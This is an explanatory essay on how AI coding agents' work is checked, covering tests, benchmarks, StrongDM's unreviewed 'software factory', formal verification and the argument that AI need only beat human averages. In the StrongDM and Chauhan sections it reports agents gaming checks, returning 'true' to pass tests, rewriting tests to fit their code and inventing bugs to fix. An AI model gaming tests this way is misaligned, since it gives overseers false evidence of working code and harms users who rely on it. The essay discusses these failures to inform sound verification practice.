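# When AI-written code counts as done: automated tests, human averages and the case for delegating coding

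## Coding agents, software tests and the meaning of "done"

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a codebase (the source files that make up a program), runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little or no human typing. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Earlier AI tools mostly offered to finish the line a programmer was already writing. Agents shift the programmer's work from writing code by hand towards directing tasks, as Xia and Miller explain in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026).

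Somebody still has to decide when the code is good enough to use. Most software teams have based that decision on automated tests and a review by another programmer. Agents can now write code faster than people can read it, so some programmers want to rely on the tests alone, and some add that the AI only has to make fewer mistakes than people do on average. Both ideas are easier to judge if you know what happens to code between the request and the customer, and what a test checks.

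### From request to release

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks for a new rule that shipping costs 5 euros, but orders of 50 euros or more ship free. Someone files the request as an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requested features, and gives it to an agent.

The agent searches the codebase for the place where the shop calculates its fees, edits the file and runs the program. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again. If the project already has tests, the agent runs those too, and it usually adds some of its own. This loop of editing, running and reading is the main difference between an agent and a chatbot that prints code for someone to copy, and it can repeat many times with nobody watching. When the agent stops, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for checking, with a description and a line-by-line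 comparison of the old and new code.

The pull request triggers continuous integration, or CI. A server builds the program from a fresh copy of the codebase that includes the change, then runs the project's tests, often along with tools that look for style errors and known security holes. The fresh copy matters because code that works on one machine may depend on a file that exists only there. If a check fails, the agent or a person revises the code.

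The change then needs approval. Traditionally, a maintainer, a programmer responsible for the codebase, reads the change and either accepts it or asks for corrections. Another AI can now do this review. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some teams skip human review and accept any change that passes the automated checks.

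Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared codebase, which everyone else on the project then builds on. Deployment puts the merged code on the servers or devices where customers use it. Careful teams deploy to a small share of customers first, so they can withdraw the change if errors rise. Xia and Miller stress that deployment is only the beginning, since later programmers will extend, repair or delete the change.

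### What a test checks

A software test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and checks what comes out. Here is what an agent might write for the shop, in the programming language Python, with two tests below the function:

```python
def shipping_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_small_order_pays_shipping():
    assert shipping_fee(20) == 5

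def test_large_order_ships_free():
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 0
```

Each `assert` line makes its test fail unless the comparison after it is true. Both of these are unit tests, the smallest of the common kinds:

- A unit test runs one small piece of the program, usually a single function, on its own.
- An integration test runs several pieces together, for instance the fee calculation with the database that stores the orders.
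- An end-to-end test operates the whole product the way a customer would. It opens the shop in a browser, fills a basket, pays with a dummy card and reads the total off the page.
- A regression test guards something that already works, so that a later change cannot quietly break it. The name describes a purpose, so a test of any size can serve as one.

Unit tests run in milliseconds and show roughly where the fault is. End-to-end tests check something closer to what customers care about, but they are slow and sometimes fail because a page loaded late, even though nothing is wrong with the code.

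In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about working with agents, adds that any test accompanying a change should fail if someone removes the change. A test that passes with or without the new code gives no evidence about it. He also wants someone to try the change by hand first, and reports regretting it almost every time he skipped that step because an automated test seemed to cover it.

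Every test needs a source for its right answers. In the shop, the source is the owner's request, which serves as the specification, a statement of what the software is supposed to do. Somebody worked out the 5 and the 0 on the right of the `==` signs by applying that statement to orders of 20 and 80 euros. Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output on a given input is right. Here the oracle is a number typed into the test, but it could also be an older version of the program that everyone trusts, or a person checking the output on a screen.

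Testers can easily work out the right output for a shipping fee, but nobody may know it in advance for a weather model or a program that ranks search results. In those cases, testers fall back on weaker oracles, such as "it should not crash" or "the answer should not change if the same data arrives in a different order".

### False passes and false rejections

The shop's function has a mistake. The owner said 50 euros *or more*, but the code checks for `> 50`, so a customer who spends exactly 50 euros pays for shipping. Both tests still pass because neither tries 50. This is a false pass, meaning a faulty change that passes all the checks applied to it. Adding `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0` would have exposed the mistake, but someone had to think of testing that amount.

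Checks can also err in the other direction. Suppose the owner later asks for the function to refuse negative totals, and the project contains this test:

```python
import pytest

def test_negative_total_refused():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="negative total"):
        shipping_fee(-10)
```

The test passes only if the code produces an error of a certain type whose message contains the words "negative total". If an agent's code produces the right type of error with the message "order total cannot be below zero", the change fails even though it does everything the owner asked for. This is a false rejection, which means that the checks reject a correct change. Whoever wrote the test had one solution in mind and included its wording in the check, although the specification didn't require it.

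The two errors have different consequences, at least at first. A false rejection wastes time, and an agent will often get past it by adjusting the message until the test passes. A false pass lets faulty code reach customers. An agent that works until its tests pass will stop at the first version that passes, even if that version contains `> 50`.

A third kind of error arises when the specification leaves a case open, so comparing the code with the specification won't reveal it. If a customer applies a 10-euro voucher to a basket worth 55 euros, for example, the owner's rule leaves open whether the order ships free. The agent has to pick an answer, probably without noticing, and a test based on the same request won't show whether the owner would agree.

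### Four meanings of "done"

Software teams argued about when work was finished long before they had agents. In Scrum, a popular method for organising work in short cycles, each team is meant to write down a "definition of done". *What is a Definition of Done?*, from the training organisation Scrum.org, describes this as a commitment by the developers that covers every standard an increment (a working addition to the product) must meet before release. *The "Definition of Done" for AI Agents* (2026), from the same organisation, lists code review, unit tests, integration tests and documentation as things no team should ship without. Writing the list down helps a team avoid disagreements over whether a feature without tests is done. The list includes both jobs that a machine can carry out and jobs that have usually needed a human reader, and much of the dispute about agents is over which jobs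 can move from one group to the other.

When people say an agent has finished a task, they may mean only that it ended its loop and reported success. It may have done so because the work was complete or because it had misread the request.

They may mean that the checks passed. The shop's faulty function is done in this sense.

They may mean that a maintainer accepted the change. This adds a judgment, since maintainers reject working code for reasons that few tests cover, such as duplicating an existing function or being written in a way that nobody will be able to follow in a year. The value of that judgment depends on how closely the maintainer looked, and it adds very little to the test results if they only checked that the tests passed.

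Or they may mean that the change met the user's need, so that the customer with exactly 50 euros of goods gets free shipping and the owner is content with how the code handles vouchers. People often learn whether it did only after deployment, sometimes months later.

People quote a figure for one meaning of "done" as if it measured another. Xia and Miller write that almost everything researchers know about the quality of agents' code comes from measurements at or before the merge. Companies' internal numbers need the same care. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026. Another Claude model judges those sessions, and it counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. That is a sensible thing to track, and stricter than checking only that the agent stopped, but a false pass that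 nobody noticed during the session could still count as a success.

### How a benchmark scores a fix

The best-known tests of coding ability score code by whether it passes automated checks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs a real issue with the pull request that resolved it.

The benchmark's builders look for merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. As *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) recounts, they then run those tests to confirm that they fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. The AI system receives the old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests that will score it.

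Suppose a customer complains about paying for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, and a programmer changes `>` to `>=` and adds the missing test for 50. In a benchmark problem based on this fix, the new test would be the "fail-to-pass" test, and the tests for 20 and 80 euros, which already passed, would be regression tests. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) summarizes the rule that an entry counts as resolved only if the patch passes the tests that reveal the issue and keeps the existing ones passing. An agent that made shipping free for everybody would pass the new test but fail the one for 20 euros and get no credit. An agent that wrote `> 45` would pass all three tests and get full credit, even though an order of 47 euros would wrongly ship free.

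In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Models have since saturated the benchmark, scoring about as high as its questions allow. Anthropic notes that such benchmarks often have a ceiling below 100% because some of the questions or answers are faulty. Scoring does not involve maintainers reading the patches or users running them.

### How much code is at stake

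In its October 2026 securities filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Average daily code per engineer from July through September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro, who reported on the filing in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), notes that the company does not define a "contribution" or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

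An earlier figure from Anthropic is narrower and easier to interpret. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines that the company merged into production, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in May 2026 as in 2024. The jump from eight to 45 within one quarter may partly reflect a change in what the company counted.

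Other companies report the same trend. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that engineers still approve that code, and cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

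More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's own count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Researchers who look for traces of agents in open-source projects get lower numbers. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes 6.7% of non-bot activity in the projects it followed to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December. That study counts commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, and its AI share includes only those it can trace to an agent. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found signs of agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by late February.

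The percentage of code written by AI depends heavily on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that including throwaway scripts can raise the AI's share, and adds that nobody knows how much a given share of AI-written code speeds up engineers.

For checking, though, volume matters more than share. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and spends the same hours reading it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic says human review is already a bottleneck in its own work. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers, or rely more on automated checks to approve code.

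The case for delegating coding to AI depends on what passing tests can show about a change that no person has read, and on whether it is enough for an AI to make fewer mistakes than human programmers do on average.

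## The view that automated checks can replace human code review

Programmers who hold this view think reading is a slow and unreliable way to find faults in code, so they would put that effort into better automated checks. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), an essay about supervising agents, gives a moderate version of the view. It holds that something has to examine every change once the stakes rise, and that the automated checks must be strong enough to do so if no person will.

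StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has taken this view about as far as it goes, describing its method as what happens when "validation replaces code review". Dan Luu, a programmer who spent his first decade at a chip company, argues that he has seen a workplace without routine review produce better products than those with it. Neither would trust just two unit tests like the ones for the shop's shipping fee.

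### StrongDM's software factory

In July 2025 Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, set up a three-person team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) tells anyone who wants to copy the team's approach that people must not write or review the code. He adds that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, still has room to improve.

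McCarthy traces the idea to a change he noticed in late 2024. With earlier models, errors accumulated over a long task until the program stopped working. Starting with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5, long runs tended to leave the program more correct than before.

In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes the team's software, which managed users' permissions across several connected services. He remarks that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

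Work starts with a "seed", which can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. Agents write code from the seed and run it through a set of checks, and the results go back to the agents as new input. In StrongDM's *The Principles*, this loop runs until the hidden checks pass and keep passing.

At first the team used ordinary tests, and the agents took shortcuts such as `return true`. For example, a function that decides whether an employee may open a file might be tested only with an employee who should have access. If the function always returns true, it passes that test but lets everyone open every file. Adding similar tests helps only so much while they are in the codebase, because an agent can also rewrite a test to fit its code.

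So the team wrote scenarios, which are stories that follow a user from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase, where the coding agents could not see them. In a scenario for this product, a new finance employee might ask for a spreadsheet in Slack, get a manager's approval and open the file, while a colleague in another department still can't open it. McCarthy compares the hidden scenarios to a holdout set in machine learning, the data that researchers keep out of training to test whether a model has learned a general pattern or just memorised its examples.

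Running such a story requires Slack, which won't let a test program send it requests thousands of times an hour. The team had agents build working imitations of six services: Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive, Google Sheets and Okta, which companies use to manage employee logins. As Willison understood it, they gave an agent the public documentation of a service's API (the set of requests it accepts from other programs) and had it write a self-contained program that answers the same requests. Taylor wanted each imitation to work with the popular software libraries used to connect to the real service. The team then compares each imitation, or "digital twin", with the live service until it stops finding differences, according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*. The team can also use the twins to simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause on a real service.

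Someone still has to decide whether a run through a scenario went well. Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents of its own, so the same scenario can play out differently each time, and McCarthy gave up on a single pass or fail. He asks what fraction of all observed runs, through all the scenarios, would probably satisfy the user, and calls this fraction "satisfaction". If the team runs scenario *i* a total of $n_i$ times, and $J_{ij}$ is 1 when the judge accepts run *j* and 0 when it doesn't, then for *m* scenarios:

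$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} J_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i}$$

With 50 scenarios, 20 runs of each and 980 accepted runs, satisfaction is 980 / 1,000, or 98%.

The judge is usually another language model rather than a customer, and its mistakes can inflate measured satisfaction. If 90% of runs would satisfy a user and the judge wrongly accepts half of the rest, measured satisfaction is 95%. The 98% above could also mean either occasional failures across many scenarios or one scenario in 50 that always fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) likewise warns that replacing a question about usefulness with a metric requires care.

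Chauhan has since written up what he learned in navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026). He wants every bug fix to come with a run that fails before the change and passes after it, and he keeps the check out of reach of the agent that wrote the code. He also insists that an agent be free to conclude that no change is needed, because in his experience an agent given a ticket for a nonexistent bug will invent one and fix it. He acknowledges that problems can remain even with these precautions. The check may test for the wrong thing, the agent may learn to pass the checks without meeting the user's needs, or a twin may gradually stop matching the service it imitates.

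McCarthy's post shows that a small team can build substantial software this way. It doesn't report how many bugs customers later encountered, so it can't show whether the software was better or worse than reviewed code. Delinea, another security firm, completed its purchase of StrongDM a month after the post (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*), but the sale doesn't settle that question either.

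At least one similar attempt went badly. Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran an automated code factory for about four months while nobody read the code, and it ended in a failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026), which retells this, says a team can leave agents unattended only where it has checks that use few resources, run often and are hard to fake. Price is also a problem. Willison calculates that $1,000 a day comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer, and says the method interests him far less if it costs that much.

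### Luu's case from a chip maker

Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, gives a bug count, which McCarthy does not, though it comes from a different industry and predates coding agents. It is from Centaur, where he worked until 2013, a small company that designed x86 processors, the family of chips found in most PCs. When he left, Centaur had roughly 20 logic designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that generated and ran tests around the clock. Designers did not review each other's code unless someone wanted a second opinion on a tricky part. The company had no unit tests and almost no hand-written tests, and it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

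Programs generated the tests at random. About 80% of the machines ran new tests, and the other 20% reran old ones that had once caught a bug. Running all the old tests took three months, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change and left the rest to the machines. One or two engineers sorted the new failures into real bugs and mistakes in the test generator.

Luu argues for working this way mostly on grounds of efficiency. A typical software team runs the same tests on every pull request. He thinks running a thousand different tests will nearly always find more bugs than running one test a thousand times, using the same machine time.

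Luu makes the same comparison with reading code. As an experiment, Centaur once had a group of people read through all of the code, and Luu remembers them finding a low single-digit number of bugs. He grants that people who rarely review code are probably not very good at it, but he says that even the best reviewer he can imagine would find far fewer bugs per hour than Centaur's median test engineer.

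People often tell Luu that skipping review is too risky for a product with millions of users. He answers that they rely on review and ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per head as Centaur. He says he could see their point if a company that depended on review had even a hundredth of Centaur's bug rate.

Testing took 55% of the engineering effort. Half of the engineers tested full time, and for about 10% of the year everybody stopped adding features and hunted for bugs, which left 50% × 90% = 45% for development. Luu thinks the biggest difference from a normal software company was probably that testing was a proper career there, with the same pay and standing as design. A team that drops code review and keeps its old tests has copied the lack of review but not the testing that went with it.

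The account is also one man's memory of one company, and it can't separate the effect of skipping review from the effects of everything else Centaur did. An x86 chip has to run existing programs exactly as Intel's chips do, so its testers have an unusually clear standard for correct behavior. Luu has often heard the objection that hardware is different. He replies that he has since tried the approach on every kind of software people named as an exception and that it worked each time, but he gives no bug rates for those projects. I think his account is good evidence that heavy testing can make routine review nearly redundant in a suitable setting, but weaker evidence of how many settings are suitable.

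Luu does not think agents can supply such testing by themselves. As of June 2026, he finds that when someone just tells an agent to write tests, people who care about quality rate the results between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer he quotes, describes the agents' standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Random test generators written by agents do better and often expose serious bugs within minutes, but they omit basic cases that a person in a hurry would have covered. Luu warns that with hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything the tests don't check will quickly get worse.

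He has not found a way to make agents close these gaps without outside help, such as support tickets from customers. He built a system at work that turns these tickets into proposed fixes and tries to extend the tests to catch the same bug if it recurs. His employer still has people review the fixes.

### Types and static analysis

The stronger checks that take the least effort don't run the program. A type checker reads the source code, including notes on what kind of value each function accepts and returns. If the shop's code declares that `order_total` is a number, the checker rejects any code that would pass in the text "50" straight from a web form. It covers every call in the code, including those that no test reaches. It can't distinguish `>` from `>=` in the shipping rule, because both versions take a number and return a number.

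Other static analysis tools search for risky patterns, such as a database command that includes unchecked text from a user. Teams can add rules, for instance to stop the code that draws web pages from accessing payment records. These tools catch known kinds of mistakes and sometimes flag harmless code, but they can't check whether the code does what the owner asked for.

### Property-based testing

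A property-based test states something that should be true for every valid input, and a generator then supplies the inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the goal as

$$\forall x \in X:\ pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

The property *P* should hold between every input *x* that meets the function's conditions and its output *f(x)*, but the test can only try a sample. Hypothesis, the main Python library for this kind of testing, tries 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis "shrinks" it by searching for a simpler one that also fails.

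Suppose the shop lets customers pay in monthly instalments. The owner wants the instalments to add up to the price and to differ by no more than one cent. An agent writes this function, which counts in cents, and a property-based test for it:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def instalments(total, n):
    share = total // n          # divide and round down
    return [share] * (n - 1) + [total - share * (n - 1)]

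@given(st.integers(0, 100_000), st.integers(1, 12))
def test_adds_up(total, n):
    assert sum(instalments(total, n)) == total
```

For 1,000 cents in three parts, the function correctly returns 333, 333 and 334. Hypothesis will never find a counterexample to the test, because the last instalment is whatever remains of the price. But the test covers only half of the owner's request. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example in which a sorting function loses some of the items but still passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order.

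Agents can find real bugs with property-based testing when they look for properties in a program's documentation. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent on 100 Python packages and got 984 bug reports. They checked 50 of the better-scoring reports by hand and judged 56% valid. Each valid bug cost about $10 to find. One of these bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function for drawing random numbers sometimes returned negative values from a distribution that has none.

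Some false alarms occurred because the agent lacked information about what the programmers intended. For example, it reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was deliberate and came from a difference between calendars.

Naziri and colleagues applied the same agent design, with newer models, to databases, compilers and other large programs. They filed 180 reports, of which 44 duplicated bugs that others had reported. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected three and not yet answered the rest. In 78% of the tests, the property being tested came from the program's documentation. Mature software has documentation that people wrote and users have argued over for years, but a feature that an agent has just written may have no documentation, or only what the same agent wrote.

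### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests can catch mistakes. A tool makes many copies of working code, each with one small deliberate change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on every copy, or "mutant". A mutant is "killed" if any test fails. If all the tests pass, the mutant survives, and the team has found a mistake that its tests would miss.

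$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

An equivalent mutant is one whose change makes no difference to what the program does, so no test could kill it. Here are four mutants of the instalment function, with their results for 1,000 cents in three parts:

| Change | Instalments | Sum | `test_adds_up` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total // n` becomes `total * n` | 3000, 3000, −5000 | 1000 | passes |
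| first `n - 1` becomes `n + 1` | 333, 333, 333, 333, 334 | 1666 | fails |
| `total - share` becomes `total + share` | 333, 333, 1666 | 2332 | fails |
| second `n - 1` becomes `n + 1` | 333, 333, −332 | 334 | fails |

None of the four is equivalent, so the score is 3 / 4, or 75%. The survivor charges a customer 30 euros twice for a 10-euro purchase and then refunds 50. Anyone who sees that will realise that the test says nothing about the size of each instalment, and can add the missing property:

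```python
@given(st.integers(0, 100_000), st.integers(1, 12))
def test_nearly_equal(total, n):
    parts = instalments(total, n)
    assert max(parts) - min(parts) <= 1
```

The new test kills the survivor. It also fails on the agent's original function. Two cents in three parts come out as 0, 0 and 2. At a more realistic price, a customer who pays 11.99 euros over twelve months owes 99 cents eleven times and then 1.10 euros. A correct version hands out the leftover cents one at a time:

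```python
def instalments(total, n):
    share, rest = divmod(total, n)   # quotient and remainder
    return [share + 1] * rest + [share] * (n - rest)
```

A perfect mutation score would not have guaranteed this discovery. An ordinary test expecting 333, 333 and 334 for 1,000 cents would have killed all four mutants and scored 100%, even though the function was wrong. The score measures whether tests fail when the existing code is changed slightly. If the code ignores a requirement, there may be nothing to mutate. Mutation testing is also slow on large projects because every mutant needs its own test run.

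### Fuzzing and differential testing

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, often damaged copies of valid ones, and checks for crashes, freezes and attempts to access memory the program shouldn't. Because it doesn't check whether the output is correct, it can run unattended for months, but it will miss a bug that makes a shop's software charge the wrong amount without crashing. Luu uses the word more loosely, for almost any testing with random inputs, including tests that check the results.

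Fuzzers and property-based tests find different bugs. Naziri and colleagues compared their agent with specialised fuzzers on GCC and Clang, two programs that translate C code into machine instructions. The fuzzers MetaMut and GrayC found 23 and four crashes, and the agent's tests found four, with no crash in common. Most of the bugs the agent found across all the programs were wrong results, which a search for crashes would have missed.

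Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that ought to agree and reports any difference. The shop could run last year's orders through its old and new fee calculations and look at every order where the fee changed. Nobody has to work out the right fees first. StrongDM does much the same when it compares a twin with the live service. The technique suits rewrites and translations from one programming language to another, where an older program exists. It can't help with an entirely new feature, and it misses any mistake that both programs make.

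When there is only one program, testers can sometimes compare its outputs with each other. In a "metamorphic" test, they run the program on two inputs whose outputs should be related in a known way. For example, the sine of *x* should equal the sine of π − *x*, so testers can check that the two results match without knowing the correct value.

### Machine-checked proof

All of these tests try only some inputs, while formal verification aims to cover every input. Someone writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a person or an AI then writes a proof that the code meets it. A program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

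Machine-checked proof suits AI well, because nobody has to trust the proof's author or even read the proof. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), the creator of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, argues that good engineers have always known what they wanted to build, but proving it correct took too much work. If AI reduces that effort to almost nothing, he expects months of testing to shrink to hours.

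Formally verifying software now takes less work than it used to. The first version of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the original program, took about three person-years to build. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents moved a later version, about 149,000 lines long, from the proof language Rocq to Lean in six weeks.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) tested whether models could write short programs together with their proofs. The models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, but only 26.8% in Lean. By August 2026, researchers were testing agents on whole codebases. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with several modules each, and the best agent wrote and proved everything in 27 of them. Ten of the projects were not completed by any agent.

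Larger results followed that autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced more than three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

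A proof shows only that code meets its specification, though, and the specification may be incomplete. If the shop's specification required only that the instalments add up to the price, the agent's faulty function would meet it for every possible input, and a proof checker would be right to accept a proof of that. It would also accept a proof for the mutant that charges 30 euros twice and refunds 50.

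Real systems have this problem. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published method for generating verified code and ran it on a set of short programming problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal requirement for their output, so the verifier had confirmed only more basic properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% had a requirement tied to a separately written specification. That figure may slightly understate how many had a meaningful requirement, since a program can include one without referring to a separate specification.

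Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires the tie, but 11.48% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests. Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it.

Careful people make such mistakes too. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand, then let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. An existing program can serve as the standard instead of a new specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it gives the same results as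 the old one, including any results that are wrong.

A proof also covers only the part of the system that it describes. According to slides from Lean (2026), an AI translated zlib, a common data compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed this version and found two bugs, both outside the proof. One was in unverified code for reading archive files, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs. The application code itself had no memory errors across 105 million runs, a result that jmason.ie (2026) calls very exciting.

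Even the proof checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let through an invalid proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since prepared a fix. Several independent checkers also exist, so a team can run an important proof through more than one.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), from MIT, gives the most detailed account of the role people still have. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel that people had written for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. Part of their main theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed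 errors. A machine that never printed anything would also satisfy this, so they ran the system to check that it responds.

The checker verified the proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to inspect it. They still had to decide what to prove and design much of the proof, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

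## The view that AI need only outperform humans on average

StrongDM and Centaur wanted checks that would catch nearly everything. Other programmers think this standard is too strict. They argue that people have always shipped faulty code, so an AI that does less damage is already an improvement. Supporters of this average-performance argument usually explain it with the example of driverless cars.

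### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human programmers write faulty code too, and human reviewers miss many of the faults.
2. If an AI doesn't write a piece of code, a person will. The alternative to AI code is therefore human code, not perfect code.
3. The choice between them should depend on how much harm to expect from each.
4. So people should delegate coding to AI once its expected harm is lower, even though it will still sometimes fail.

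Randy Ng, a developer and writer, calls his version the "Waymo Rule", after the company that runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars crash, but less often than human drivers. According to AI Productivity's *AI Code Doesn't Need to Be Perfect*, Ng wants programmers to ask whether the AI's code is more reliable than what they would have written themselves. He still runs static analysis and property-based tests, but he has given up on formal verification because he trusts GPT-5.4 to get things right most of the time.

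In *AI writes buggy/bloated/inefficient code. Who cares?*, Palmer writes that "Legacy systems got hacked every day, before AI" and would settle the matter by checking whether apps written with AI have more or fewer data breaches on average. In Codeminer42's *The Double Standard Is Killing AI Adoption in Your Team*, a programmer at a software consultancy complains that AI and human code are treated unequally, since customers paid for plenty of badly built human software and "nobody demanded perfection from those codebases".

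Willison has drifted towards the same position without much enthusiasm. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he admits that he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for software that other people depend on. He compares this to being a manager at larger companies, where if another team gave him an image-resizing service, he read the instructions, used it, and looked at the code only when something broke. He worries that each success with an agent makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

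Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is shakier, because agents make code so cheap that people ask for software they would otherwise have done without. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as before, most of it doesn't replace code that a person would have written. Suppose an agent adds a wish list to an online shop, and the wish list leaks customers' addresses. It's no defence that a human programmer might have written a less secure one if the owner would never have paid a human to write it.

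### The expected cost of a task

The third premise becomes clearer as a sum. For a given task, let *W* be the cost of writing the code and *V* the cost of checking it. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a fault of kind *k* gets past the checks, and $L_k$ the loss if it does. Delegating to the AI makes sense when

$$W_{AI} + V_{AI} + \sum_k p_{AI,k}\,L_k \;<\; W_{H} + V_{H} + \sum_k p_{H,k}\,L_k$$

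where *H* stands for the human programmer. Here is the sum for a small change to the shop, with invented numbers and a single kind of fault that costs the owner 1,000 euros:

| Arrangement | Writing | Checking | Chance of a fault | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes, colleague reviews | €120 | €30 | 5% | €50 | €200 |
| Agent writes, nobody reviews | €5 | €0 | 8% | €80 | €85 |
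| Agent writes, person reviews | €5 | €30 | 3% | €30 | €65 |

The unreviewed agent lets through more faults than the human programmer, but it is still a better deal because it saves so much on writing the code. So by this argument, an AI can be the better choice even if it makes more mistakes than people.

Supporters tend to leave out the last row. Reviewing the agent's work costs 30 euros and prevents 50 euros of expected loss, so the owner should still pay for it. The review is worthwhile unless a fault costs less than 600 euros, since 5% of 600 is 30. An AI can greatly outperform human programmers and still need a reviewer, because the value of a review depends on how many faults the reviewer would catch and what they would cost. Webb, in *The Rsync thing was inevitable and it’s happening everywhere*, thinks AI now codes as competently as an engineer and is just as flawed, and concludes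 that every line still needs thorough testing.

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents can now do everything human reviewers do, at lower cost. He notes that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and research at Microsoft found that reviewers rarely catch deep errors in logic. As AI reviewers improve, fewer faults remain for a person to find, but that person's time costs just as much. Monperrus believes that for most routine changes, human review already costs more than it is worth.

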